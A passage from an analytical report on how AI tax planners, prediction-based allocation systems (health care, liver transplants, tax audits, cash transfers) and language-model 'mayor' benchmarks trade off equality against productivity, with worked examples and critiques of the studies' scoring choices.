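and the best rate is 39 percent. Output falls from 10 to 6.1. The low earner's utility rises from 0.50 to 1.38, and the high earner's falls from 4.50 to 2.86.

The Saez formula gives the same answer. For a flat tax, a is 1 and G becomes an average weighted by income, which is 0.36 in this example. The elasticity is 1, so the rate is 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or 39 percent. With equal weights, G is 1 and the rate is zero.

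| Tax rate | Output | Utility, equal weights | Utility, inverse-income weights | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 4.95 | 1.18 | 2.52 |
| 39% | 6.1 | 4.24 | 1.52 | 3.12 |
| 66% | 3.4 | 2.82 | 1.23 | 2.48 |

In both of the last two columns, the best tax rate is near 39 percent (the exact peak for equality times productivity is 37.5 percent). But a 66 percent tax scores higher than a 10 percent tax under inverse-income weights and lower under equality times productivity. The low earner ends up with almost the same money under both taxes, 1.24 or 1.26, but works only 0.34 hours under the higher tax instead of 0.9. The rankings differ because only the score with inverse-income weights includes this saved effort.

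### A test with a known answer

Zheng and colleagues first tried their AI planner on an economy much like this one, with 100 workers who each chose their hours once. The planner learned a tax rate for each income bracket, and its rates and score were almost the same as the Saez formula's. An economy without taxes and one with simplified US federal rates both scored much lower.

The result is good evidence that the training method can find the best tax schedule when economists already know the answer. It doesn't support the choice of score, because the planner and the formula both used the one Zheng and colleagues label utilitarian, with its inverse-income weights. Utility in this economy rises in proportion to income, so a sum with equal weights would have been highest with no tax, and all the redistribution in this test comes from the weights.

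### How workers and planner learned together

The main experiments use a richer simulation called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action requires labor. Workers with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, and skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these roles.

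Each run has ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of a year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, choosing from multiples of 5 percent between 0 and 100. At the end of the year, the government collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner sees prices, incomes and what everyone owns but, as in the Mirrlees problem, it can't see workers' skill.

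Training is difficult because the planner and the workers are learning at the same time. A new tax schedule changes what is best for the workers, and their responses change what is best for the planner. Most actions also cost labor without earning anything, so an untrained worker who faces the full cost of labor and high taxes may simply learn to do nothing. The planner would then draw the wrong conclusions about how taxes affect work. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties in stages:

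1. The workers trained for 50 million steps without taxes, while the cost of labor gradually rose to its full level.
2. Taxes then began, with a cap on the highest possible rate that rose over time. The planner set almost random rates at first, so the workers learned to respond to many different schedules.
3. The randomness declined and the planner began to improve its score. Both sides continued to adapt until the taxed phase had lasted a billion steps.

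When the randomness declined too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

Zheng and colleagues trained separate planners on two scores. One was workers' utility weighted by inverse income, with an extra coin adding less utility the more coins a worker has. The other was equality times productivity, which gives the richest worker no weight.

### Gains over the Saez tax

| Score | Gain over the Saez tax, four workers | Gain over the Saez tax, ten workers |
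|---|---|---|
| Utility, inverse-income weights | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

These results come from a map where workers could reach every area. Zheng and colleagues also tested four maps divided by water. The planner had the highest average for both scores in all six settings, though in one its lead over US rates on equality times productivity was too small to be statistically reliable.

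The ranking of the other policies depended on the score. The Saez tax always beat US rates on weighted utility, but US rates often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. One reason may be that only weighted utility counts effort, as the two-worker example shows. Another is that Zheng and colleagues put inverse-income weights into the Saez formula whichever score they used. They retuned the elasticity for each score, but the formula was still designed to maximize weighted utility. This mismatch probably also helps explain why the AI planner's lead over the Saez tax was larger on equality times productivity.

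A government choosing between the Saez tax and US rates could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same simulation, depending on which score it used. The AI planner's win over the alternatives is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the planner was trained on each score used to judge it.

### Rates that rise and fall with income

US federal tax rates rise with income, but the Saez rates fell with income in this simulation, mainly because of how incomes were distributed. When the distribution has a long upper tail, many people earn more than any given income, so a high rate at that income raises a lot of money. Zheng and colleagues capped skill, which cut off the tail. Few workers earned more than someone near the top, so a high rate there discouraged work without raising much revenue from people with higher incomes.

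With four workers, the AI planner set the highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates on income just below that range (9 to 39 coins) and above it (160 to 510). The least skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trade than under the other policies, and transfers from the most skilled worker to the rest were 46 percent larger.

The low rates on high incomes make sense because of trade. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. But when that rate went up, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. With four workers, an increase in the builder's income alone doesn't raise the planner's objective, equality times productivity. Keeping this rate low helps only because the builder's work raises the other workers' incomes and the tax revenue they share.

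The Saez formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that workers do not affect one another. The usual statistical method, which compares total income under different flat taxes, gave an elasticity of about 0.87. But when Zheng and colleagues tried many values in the formula, about 3 gave the highest score. With G and a as in the two-worker example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax from 42 percent to 18 percent.

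The higher figure lowers tax rates overall, which partly offsets the harm that high rates do through trade. It does not mean that workers respond three times as strongly as the data suggest. A real government could not find such a value by trying out dozens of tax systems, so the Saez tax in these comparisons was better tuned than it could be in practice.

### Workers who time their income

High earners in the simulation also learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. This works when tax rates fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 60 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 coins in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 80.

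Zheng and colleagues did not see this behavior under the US schedule, whose rising rates penalize uneven income. The AI planner lost more revenue to it than the other policies did, but still collected the most overall. The behavior is one of the simulation's more useful results because single-period models cannot show it. A government could respond by taxing average income over several years, but the planner could only set yearly rates.

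### When real people took the workers' place

In an earlier, 2020 version of the work, Zheng and colleagues reported a larger gain over the Saez tax, 16 percent on equality times productivity. They also had people recruited online play the game for money under an AI tax policy, without adjusting the policy for human players. The policy did about as well as the Saez tax on the balance of equality and productivity, and better on utility weighted by inverse income.

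It is encouraging that a policy trained on simulated workers still worked with people, but its 16 percent lead largely disappeared on the same score for which that lead had been reported. In earlier voting experiments by Koster and colleagues, a planner trained on rational players likewise did worse with real people than one trained on players that imitated people.

The shape of the tax schedule also changed between the two versions. The 2020 AI planner stood out for its higher top tax rate and larger net subsidies for low incomes, which is closer to what many people would expect from a planner that values equality.

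### Language models as planners and taxpayers

In *LLM Economist*, the planner and the taxpayers are language models that are used without retraining. Each model receives a written record of its past actions and how well they worked, then chooses its next action. Most experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with 100 workers whose skills match the spread of US incomes. Each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The planner can change the tax rate in each of the seven US brackets by up to 20 percentage points at a time, then waits 128 steps for the workers to adapt.

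Workers also have personas. A model might play a startup founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success, or a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. In the main comparison, each worker judges whether the taxes are acceptable, and dissatisfaction lowers their utility. The researchers set the penalty so that a poor match in one bracket halves a worker's utility from income and labor.

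The planner's schedule scored 93 percent higher than US rates, and a schedule labeled Saez scored 114 percent higher. The researchers couldn't estimate a single elasticity for seven brackets, so instead of calculating the Saez schedule from the formula, they tried changes to the planner's schedule and kept the best. The extra gain therefore shows that the planner had missed improvements to its own schedule. In a simpler version with three brackets and no judgments of satisfaction, the researchers did use the formula, again starting from the planner's solution, and the resulting schedule again scored higher than the planner's.

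Neither percentage measures how much better off people would be. Part of the gain comes from satisfying the personas. With the penalty, one worker's utility began about 30,000 below what it was without the penalty, and ended close to it. Different personas or a smaller penalty could change both the best tax schedule and the size of the gain.

The score in *LLM Economist* keeps the inverse-income weights, dividing each worker's utility by their income before tax and adding up the results. Zheng and colleagues rescaled the weights so that they always summed to 1, but *LLM Economist* doesn't, so a tax that reduces everyone's earnings increases everyone's weight. For the two workers with wages of 1 and 3, the score becomes about 1 + 4.6t, which keeps rising as the tax rate t approaches 100 percent and output approaches zero.

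The flaw may have had little effect in the researchers' runs, since the spread of incomes before tax stayed stable and they report that people worked about as much as before. Anyone who reuses the formula should rescale the weights first.

### Elections between simulated planners

The researchers also let the workers elect a planner by majority vote each tax year. Each candidate wrote a platform and proposed a tax schedule. In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other. Those two each had a utility of around 8,000, while the third had about 25 percent less.

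In the voting game by Koster and colleagues, a neglected rich player could withhold contributions, but in this run nothing protected the voter left out of the coalition. A single run with three simulated voters can't show how common such coalitions would be.

With 100 workers, the elected planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule won and drifted down when a poor one did. The researchers suggest that this turnover can sometimes find better policies than a fixed schedule when people want different things, but people would be worse off in the years when a poor schedule was in force.

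### A planner told to do what is best for society

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model more freedom to set taxes for 50 households, also played by language models, over 120 simulated months. They showed it recent incomes, wealth, productivity and equality, and asked it for tax rates that would build the society it considered best, without giving it a formula. They then judged the results by equality times productivity.

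The model therefore had to make the value judgment that Zheng and colleagues had written into their score, although the two measures in its instructions strongly hinted at what to value. After roughly 40 months, its tax policy scored higher than US rates, no taxes, and a policy labeled Saez. The advantage mostly held with other language models as the planner, though GPT-4o's score dipped after month 100.

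The economy without taxes was the least productive, with unemployment above 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent under the other policies. In Gather-Trade-Build, the economy without taxes was always the most productive. Whether redistribution raised or lowered output therefore depended on how the researchers built each simulation.

In Gather-Trade-Build, taxes reduce the reward for work, and building a house always earns the same number of coins. In *TaxAgent*, wages and prices depend on how much households spend, and the rebate gives poorer households more to spend. Wang and colleagues also measure productivity by households' wealth rather than their output in a period. We would need evidence on spending and work to judge which simulation is closer to a real economy, because training a planner in either one relies on that simulation's assumptions without testing them.

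The comparison with Saez is also doubtful. The general formula printed in the paper's appendix differs from the one above and contains no welfare weights. If people did not respond to taxes, it would set the rate at each income equal to the share of people who earn more, so the poorest would face a rate close to 100 percent and the richest a rate close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak long-run results of their Saez policy to its falling rates. If they used the formula as printed, those results are little evidence of how Saez's actual method would perform.

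### Governments that compete for capital

A single government in a closed economy can tax capital without driving it away. Guo and colleagues simulated several governments at once, each with its own households. In their simulation, capital flows from governments that tax it more than average to those that tax it less. Their training method first lets each government learn to deal with its own households, then gradually allows capital to move.

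With two governments, the method increased equality and output, but household consumption was 4.8 percent lower than under the standard method. With five governments, it produced the least inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods tested, but also the lowest output. The method with the highest output produced 8 percent more.

The score uses the logarithm of output, which helps explain this trade. At these levels of output, an 8 percent increase adds only about 0.5 percent to the score. Lowering the Gini coefficient for income from 0.37 to 0.29, the difference between the two methods, adds about 12 percent. A planner that maximizes this score will therefore give up a lot of output for a little more equality.

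Under Guo and colleagues' method, the average setting for the capital tax was higher with five governments than with two, although competition for capital might be expected to push it down. In their model, capital responds only to the difference between a government's rate and the average, so no government loses capital if they all raise their rates together. Real owners could also invest less or move their capital outside the group.

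### High rates for low earners

In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this research and point out that the original AI Economist study produced marginal tax rates above 50 percent at every income and up to 80 percent for low earners. They doubt such a policy would be politically acceptable.

A poor worker can come out ahead under a high tax rate on low incomes if the rebate is larger than the tax. Suppose a worker earns 20 coins, pays 80 percent of that in tax, and receives a rebate of 30. The worker ends up with 34 coins. Everyone with a higher income also pays 80 percent on their first 20 coins, so the rate raises money from the rich too.

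The Saez formula shows why a planner with inverse-income weights might choose this. With incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 100, the three people above the poorest have an average weight 0.64 times that of the whole group. Taking money from all three and sharing it equally among all four therefore raises the score, even though two of the three are not rich. If the tax rate at the bottom affects few people's work, the formula gives a high rate there.

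The result depends on the rebate, which in these simulations returns all the revenue as equal cash payments. A real government spends much of its revenue on other things. If it copied the rates without the payments, the low earner in the example would keep 4 coins out of 20. The high rate would also leave that worker with little reason to earn more. Both scores count this only as a loss of income or utility.

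### How far the results carry over

The small population is a limitation. With four workers, one builder's decisions can change the price of wood for everyone, which is rarely true of a single taxpayer in a real country. High earners as a group might still affect prices, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from a simulation with four workers. The AI planner's lead over the Saez tax was also smaller with ten workers than with four.

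Adding more simulated people does not by itself solve the problem. Rawat describes a later system by Mi and colleagues with 1,000 households, in which output per person under the learned policy was four times as high as under the Saez tax and nineteen times as high as under US rates. No plausible change in income tax would raise a real country's output that much, so the gain more likely means that the simulated economy breaks down under ordinary tax rates.

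The results depend as much on what the workers can do as on how many there are. In Gather-Trade-Build, workers can shift income between years but cannot hide it, move abroad or improve their skills. The planner can therefore raise more revenue from a high rate than a real government could. Rawat calls the gains over the Saez tax suggestive, not decisive, partly because the simulation leaves out these responses and partly because the ranking of the taxes depends on how they are scored.

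Zheng and colleagues adjusted labor costs and the utility curve until simulated incomes under US taxes roughly matched American incomes in 2018. The match makes the starting point more realistic, but many combinations of skill and effort could produce the same incomes and respond differently to a tax change. Tacchetti and colleagues note that estimates of the best tax rate range from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the assumed elasticity. A simulation cannot narrow that range if its labor costs are invented.

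The details of the map also had a large effect on the tax schedule. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the planner settled on similar schedules. But on the maps divided by water, the planner that maximized equality times productivity taxed high incomes at lower rates than low ones if the two most skilled workers started near the resources, and at higher rates if they didn't. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't give an intuitive explanation for these schedules, and that their results are not ready for use in real policy.

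The simulations are more useful for finding effects that a formula leaves out than for choosing a tax rate. Economists can check real data for those effects, such as the builder's effect on other people's wages or income that moves between tax years. They can also test the same proposed tax schedules using several scores, and with simulated people who respond to taxes more or less strongly, to see which schedules are still recommended.

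## Allocating scarce help by prediction

The tax planners in the last section worked in simulations, but hospitals, tax offices and aid agencies already use simpler systems to decide whom to treat, audit or pay. A program predicts some quantity for each person and ranks people by it. The agency then works down the list until it runs out of places.

If there are 100 places, serving the 100 people with the highest predictions maximizes the predicted total among those served. The prediction target (the quantity the program learns to predict) is therefore an aggregate objective in which each unit counts the same, no matter whose it is. Designers often choose a target because they already have the data. Four cases show how much that choice affects who ranks highest.

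### Health costs instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used program at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45 percent for enrollment.

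The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year. It did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, much as willingness to pay depends on income as well as on need. Spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a white patient. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

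Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, information no program has in advance, so a new prediction target would probably achieve less. To measure how much changing the target would achieve, they trained three programs that differed only in their target.

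| Prediction target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. All three programs did reasonably well at finding patients who were both ill and expensive, so a designer who checked only their accuracy could easily have missed the difference.

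The manufacturer had a reason to predict costs, since these care programs aim partly to save money. But the programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about savings would therefore have had a reason to predict avoidable costs instead, and that change alone would have raised the share to 21.0 percent.

Doctors' review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

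After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. At publication, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working to bring such improvements into a future version of the algorithm.

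### Livers and the five-year horizon

In March 2018, Britain began using a Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers from donors who had died of brain death. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score estimates how much longer each patient would live with the available liver than without a transplant. The patient with the largest estimated gain gets the first offer. But the score counts only the first five years, because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

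Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 more year without one and 12 with one.

| | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 27 years | 2 years |
| 65-year-old | 11 years | 4 years |

The younger patient ranks first by the lifetime total, but the older one ranks first by the five-year total. In this example, the younger patient would come first only with a horizon longer than 14 years.

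The cap also makes most groups' expected survival with a transplant look similar, at about 4.5 years out of a possible 5, because about 85 percent of recipients survive five years. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon patients would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the developers had presented survival after a transplant as the main reason for adopting the new score. A patient group warned in 2015 that the cap would underestimate younger patients' gains.

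The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Before 2018 the gap was about 40 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. Younger and older patients often have different diseases, so the score may not explain the whole gap.

Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the regional system it replaced, but suspect that moving to a national list explains part of the improvement. The yearly figures are uneven. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10 to 11 percent in the years before the change and 6 to 12 percent in the years after it.

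Whether the score is unfair depends partly on what makes someone badly off. A ranking by short-term survival gives priority to the worst off if they are the people most at risk of dying soon, but can put them last if they are the people who have had the shortest lives. Counting survival over a whole lifetime would usually help younger patients, but the aim would be to increase total years gained, and the score would still have no term for inequality.

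The National Health Service (NHS) has revised the score since 2018 without removing the cap. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the estimates behind the score on October 4, 2022. The earlier version predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme. In May 2023, the NHS also stopped counting whether a patient was in the hospital. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), seven patient groups were still asking for more weight on years gained after the fifth.

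An official review then proposed larger changes. In *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, responds to the draft and lists some of the recommendations: the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, its score should reflect need, including quality of life, and patients should be able to appeal. A score based on need would not automatically help younger patients, because the current score already ranks people largely by their risk of dying soon. The effect on younger patients would depend heavily on how the new score measured quality of life.

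NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in effect from October 3, 2025, lists only two changes from the previous version, and neither changes the horizon. In December 2025, the transplant service's medical director announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*), so the redesigned score was not yet in use at the end of 2025.

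### Which taxpayers to audit

An audit is a burden, so being ranked high for one is a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, compares ways of choosing whom to audit. It uses about 71,900 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which show how common errors are in the whole population. High earners were the most likely to understate their tax by more than $200, and they also understated it by the largest average amount. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than almost any other income group.

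Black and colleagues trained one program to predict the chance of an understatement above $200 and another to predict its expected size. Each selected 0.644 percent of taxpayers for audit, or about 1.1 million. The researchers also ranked taxpayers by expected understatement divided by the cost of the audit, with a budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits.

| Ranked by | Who receives most audits | Revenue found | Cost to the IRS | Audits that found no significant error |
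|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | Lower-middle and middle incomes, nobody in the top fifth | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion | 3.5% |
| Expected size of the error | High incomes | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion | 23.3% |
| Expected size per dollar of audit cost | Almost only low incomes | $21.1 billion | $0.125 billion | 35% |

The first result is surprising because errors are more common among high earners. This is probably because high earners' errors are harder to predict. A program may assign a very high probability of error to a particular low earner and a lower one to any particular high earner, even if high earners make more mistakes on average. An older, simpler method, closer to what the IRS had used, audited more high earners and found $6.07 billion. The newer program predicted errors better but found half as much money.

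Predicting the size of a taxpayer's error instead of the chance of one shifted audits toward high earners and more than tripled revenue. Adding group-fairness constraints to the model that predicted the chance of an error reduced revenue, in the worst case to $0.53 billion. The disadvantage of predicting size is that more people who owe little or nothing are audited.

After subtracting the cost of audits, predicting the size of an error still brings in more than predicting the chance of one, $9.72 billion against $2.97 billion. The shift to low earners comes from dividing the money an audit finds by what the audit costs. Suppose an in-person audit costs $1,000 and finds $10,000, while a mail audit costs $25 and finds $500. If the IRS can do only one audit, the in-person audit brings in $9,000 after costs and the mail audit brings in $475. But if the IRS has $1,000 to spend, it can do 40 mail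 audits and find $20,000, twice what one in-person audit finds. In the real data, audits in the highest income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

Auditing poor people costs little partly because the IRS chooses to audit many of them by mail and to treat silence as an admission of error. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. The IRS ruled against up to 75 percent of those audited because their reply was missing or insufficient or the mail was undeliverable. People might therefore not have owed some of the $21.1 billion. The calculation also leaves out the burden on taxpayers, such as a frozen refund that a family needs for rent.

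The budget matters as well as the target. Choosing audits by expected size alone would cost four times the $125 million budget. Within that budget, audits chosen this way would find $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for audits chosen by the chance of an error. An agency that wants to audit more high earners may therefore need more money first, even though those audits would bring in many times what they cost.

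### The most deprived or those who gain most

The care program in the first case relied on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra help. If that is wrong, a planner has to choose between helping the people who are worst off and helping those who would gain most.

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave households one-time payments of about $1,000. Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the payment, so the researchers used a randomized trial to compare households that received money with similar ones that did not. They used machine learning to predict from household characteristics how deprived a household was and how much it would gain. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017) had published a plan for the analysis in advance, in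 *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*, which reduces the risk that the researchers chose a method to fit the result.

They found that choosing households only by deprivation was not attractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive." The isoelastic formula gives a sense of what that might mean. Suppose a better-off household consumes k times as much as a poorer one and would gain m times as much from the payment. For small gains, helping the poorer household raises the score more only if

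ε > ln m / ln k

| Better-off household consumes | It gains 1.5 times as much | It gains 2 times as much | It gains 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as much | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 times as much | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 times as much | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

These examples are illustrations, not estimates from Kenya. Suppose the better-off household would gain twice as much from help as the poorer one. With the British figure of 1.3 for ε, the planner would still help the poorer household if the other consumed twice as much, but not if it consumed only 1.5 times as much. The ε needed to favor the poorer household is high when the two consume similar amounts. This may help explain the Kenyan result, since the program had already limited payments to eligible rural households. In a nationwide program, where consumption varies more, a moderate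 ε might be enough to favor the poorest.

The planner can also rank households by predicted gain multiplied by welfare weight, rather than by deprivation or gain alone. Researchers can work backward from a program's choices to infer its weights. Gains are harder to predict than deprivation, and prediction errors can change the conclusion. In an earlier version of the paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) found that a planner using simpler prediction methods could draw a different conclusion from the same experiment.

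### Better predictions or more places

An agency with a suitable target can spend money on improving its predictions or on serving more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compare these options in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025). Their prediction-access ratio is

value of slightly wider access ÷ value of slightly better prediction

A ratio below 1 means a small improvement in prediction does more to reach the worst off than a small increase in the number of people screened. The agency then has to consider what each would cost.

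Suppose an agency wants to find the poorest 100 of 1,000 families and can visit only 100. It visits the 100 families it predicts are poorest, and 40 of them are among the actual poorest 100. One in five of the families ranked just below the cutoff is too, so with ten more visits the agency would find about 2 more. With better data, it would find 45 in the original 100 visits, a gain of 5. The ratio of the gain from more visits to the gain from better data is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

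If the extra visits cost $1,000 and the data cost $4,000, finding each additional family costs $500 through visits and $800 through data, so the agency should pay for visits. If the data cost $2,000, or $400 per family, it should buy the data instead. The agency gains nothing from prediction if it can visit everyone, or from more visits if it already finds all of the poorest families.

Sometimes an agency can do without individual predictions. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt titled *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. A simple example shows how this can be true when the inequality is between areas. Suppose an agency has 100 places for families from two neighborhoods of 500 families each. If 90 percent of families in one neighborhood need help and 10 percent in the other, the agency can draw names at random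 in the first, and about 90 places will go to families in need. Perfect predictions would raise that to 100, so the agency would gain from them only if paying for them meant giving up fewer than about 10 places. If half the families in each neighborhood need help, a random draw gives only about 50 places to families in need, and the agency could give up as many as 50 places to pay for perfect predictions without helping fewer of them.

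Prediction can also take time. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), a planner can help people now or wait until it can predict their needs more accurately. In a simulation with 10,000 people, waiting could reduce the benefit when inequality was high, and a large budget could also favor acting early. For example, while an agency is still learning which tenants will lose their homes, those at greatest risk may already be losing them. An agency with enough money to help most of the tenants at risk also has less need to know which of them are at greatest risk.

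All these comparisons assume that the agency is predicting the right outcome. If hospitals had improved their cost predictions, they might have selected even fewer of the Black patients who needed care.

### A procedure for choosing a prediction target

1. Describe the outcome the program should change, and over what period, before looking at which data are available. For livers, this would have made the difference between five years and a lifetime explicit.
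2. Decide whether to rank people by how badly off they are, by how much they would gain, or by their gain times a welfare weight. If the ranking uses weights, calculate the values of ε at which the selection would change.
3. List the measurable quantities that could stand in for the outcome. For each one, look for people whose records would understate their need or overstate their fault, such as patients with poor access to care or taxpayers who never received a letter.
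4. Train a program on each candidate target and compare who ends up above the cutoff, by income, age, health and other relevant characteristics. Use the real budget and the real cost of serving each person, since either can reverse the result.
5. Estimate what the same money would achieve if it paid for more places, or if the agency chose neighborhoods instead of individuals.
6. After the launch, track the people the program turns down as well as those it selects, and let them see and challenge their scores. Narayanan and colleagues describe a 31-year-old liver patient who learned how the score treated younger people from a web app built by a surgeon's research team, after the NHS had repeatedly told her she would not understand it.

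## What language models do when asked to allocate

Researchers scored the tax planners in the earlier simulations by a formula, and often gave the planners that formula as their goal. In *Economic World Model* (2026), for example, a language model sets taxes and pensions to raise a country's output. But someone who asks a chatbot to divide an inheritance or assign shifts may not state a goal. Researchers then have to infer the model's priorities from its choices, and an unequal choice can reflect either a preference or a mistake.

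### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models each play the mayor of a small town whose 12 members were smaller language models. The mayor assigned research and math questions to members one at a time. The chosen member earned a commission even if its answer was wrong, in which case the mayor could try another member. Each mayor worked through 63 sequences of 50 questions.

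The benchmark measures fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received. If some members split all the tasks equally and the rest get none, fairness equals the fraction of members who get tasks, so 0.5 corresponds to six members out of 12. Return is the reward for correct answers divided by the processing time they took. The overall score is fairness times return.

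Shi and colleagues also tested four simple rules, shown here with three of the models.

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the few members with the highest return so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best score of any model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
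| Rule: random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score of any model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: one of the six members with the highest return so far | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put the group's productivity ahead of equality. The models' allocations were certainly unequal. GPT-5-High's fairness score is the same as if five members had shared all the work equally and the other seven had got none.

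No model reached a return of 70, but a planner that mainly prioritized productivity should have come much closer to 122. The rule that achieved 122 used only each member's record so far, which the models also received after every assignment. Both the fewest-tasks rule and the highest-return rule outscored all 20 models, and random assignment outscored 15 of them.

The models' unequal allocations came with higher returns. All 20 models beat random assignment, and 19 beat the fewest-tasks rule. But the gains were small for the amount of inequality. GPT-5-High's return was 14 percent higher than the fewest-tasks rule's, while the highest-return rule's was more than three times the fewest-tasks rule's.

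Mixing the two best rules shows how much room the models had to improve. If a designer tosses a coin before each sequence to choose between these rules, the expected fairness is 0.60 and the expected return is about 80. That return is higher than all 20 models achieved, and the mixture is fairer than 18 of them. It is fair only on average, however, since half the sequences would still be very unequal. All the models did beat the rule that chose among the top six, so a compromise that looks plausible can also do badly.

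The benchmark is better evidence of how well models balance two goals than of which goal they prefer. The mayor's instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the models saw the current Gini coefficient as they made allocations. A model that tried to be both fair and efficient, but did poorly at both, would produce results like these.

The word "utilitarian" also doesn't quite fit. In this game, members benefit from tasks because each task pays them a commission. If every commission is worth the same, a planner adding up the members' benefits has no reason to favor the most productive members. Return measures what the town gets for its money, so a model that favors return is maximizing output rather than the members' wellbeing.

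### Résumés, short answers and threats

The mayors lost some output by trusting their first impressions. At the start, each mayor saw the members' scores on standard tests of skills such as math and following instructions. These scores did not show how fast each member worked, so a member with excellent scores could still bring a poor return.

Grok-4 relied on the profiles most heavily. The number of tasks it gave each member had a correlation of 0.88 with the member's initial profile and 0.26 with the member's actual return. Grok-4 had the lowest return of the 20 models, barely above that of random assignment. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.55 with the initial profile and 0.80 with the actual return, and its own return was 58.7.

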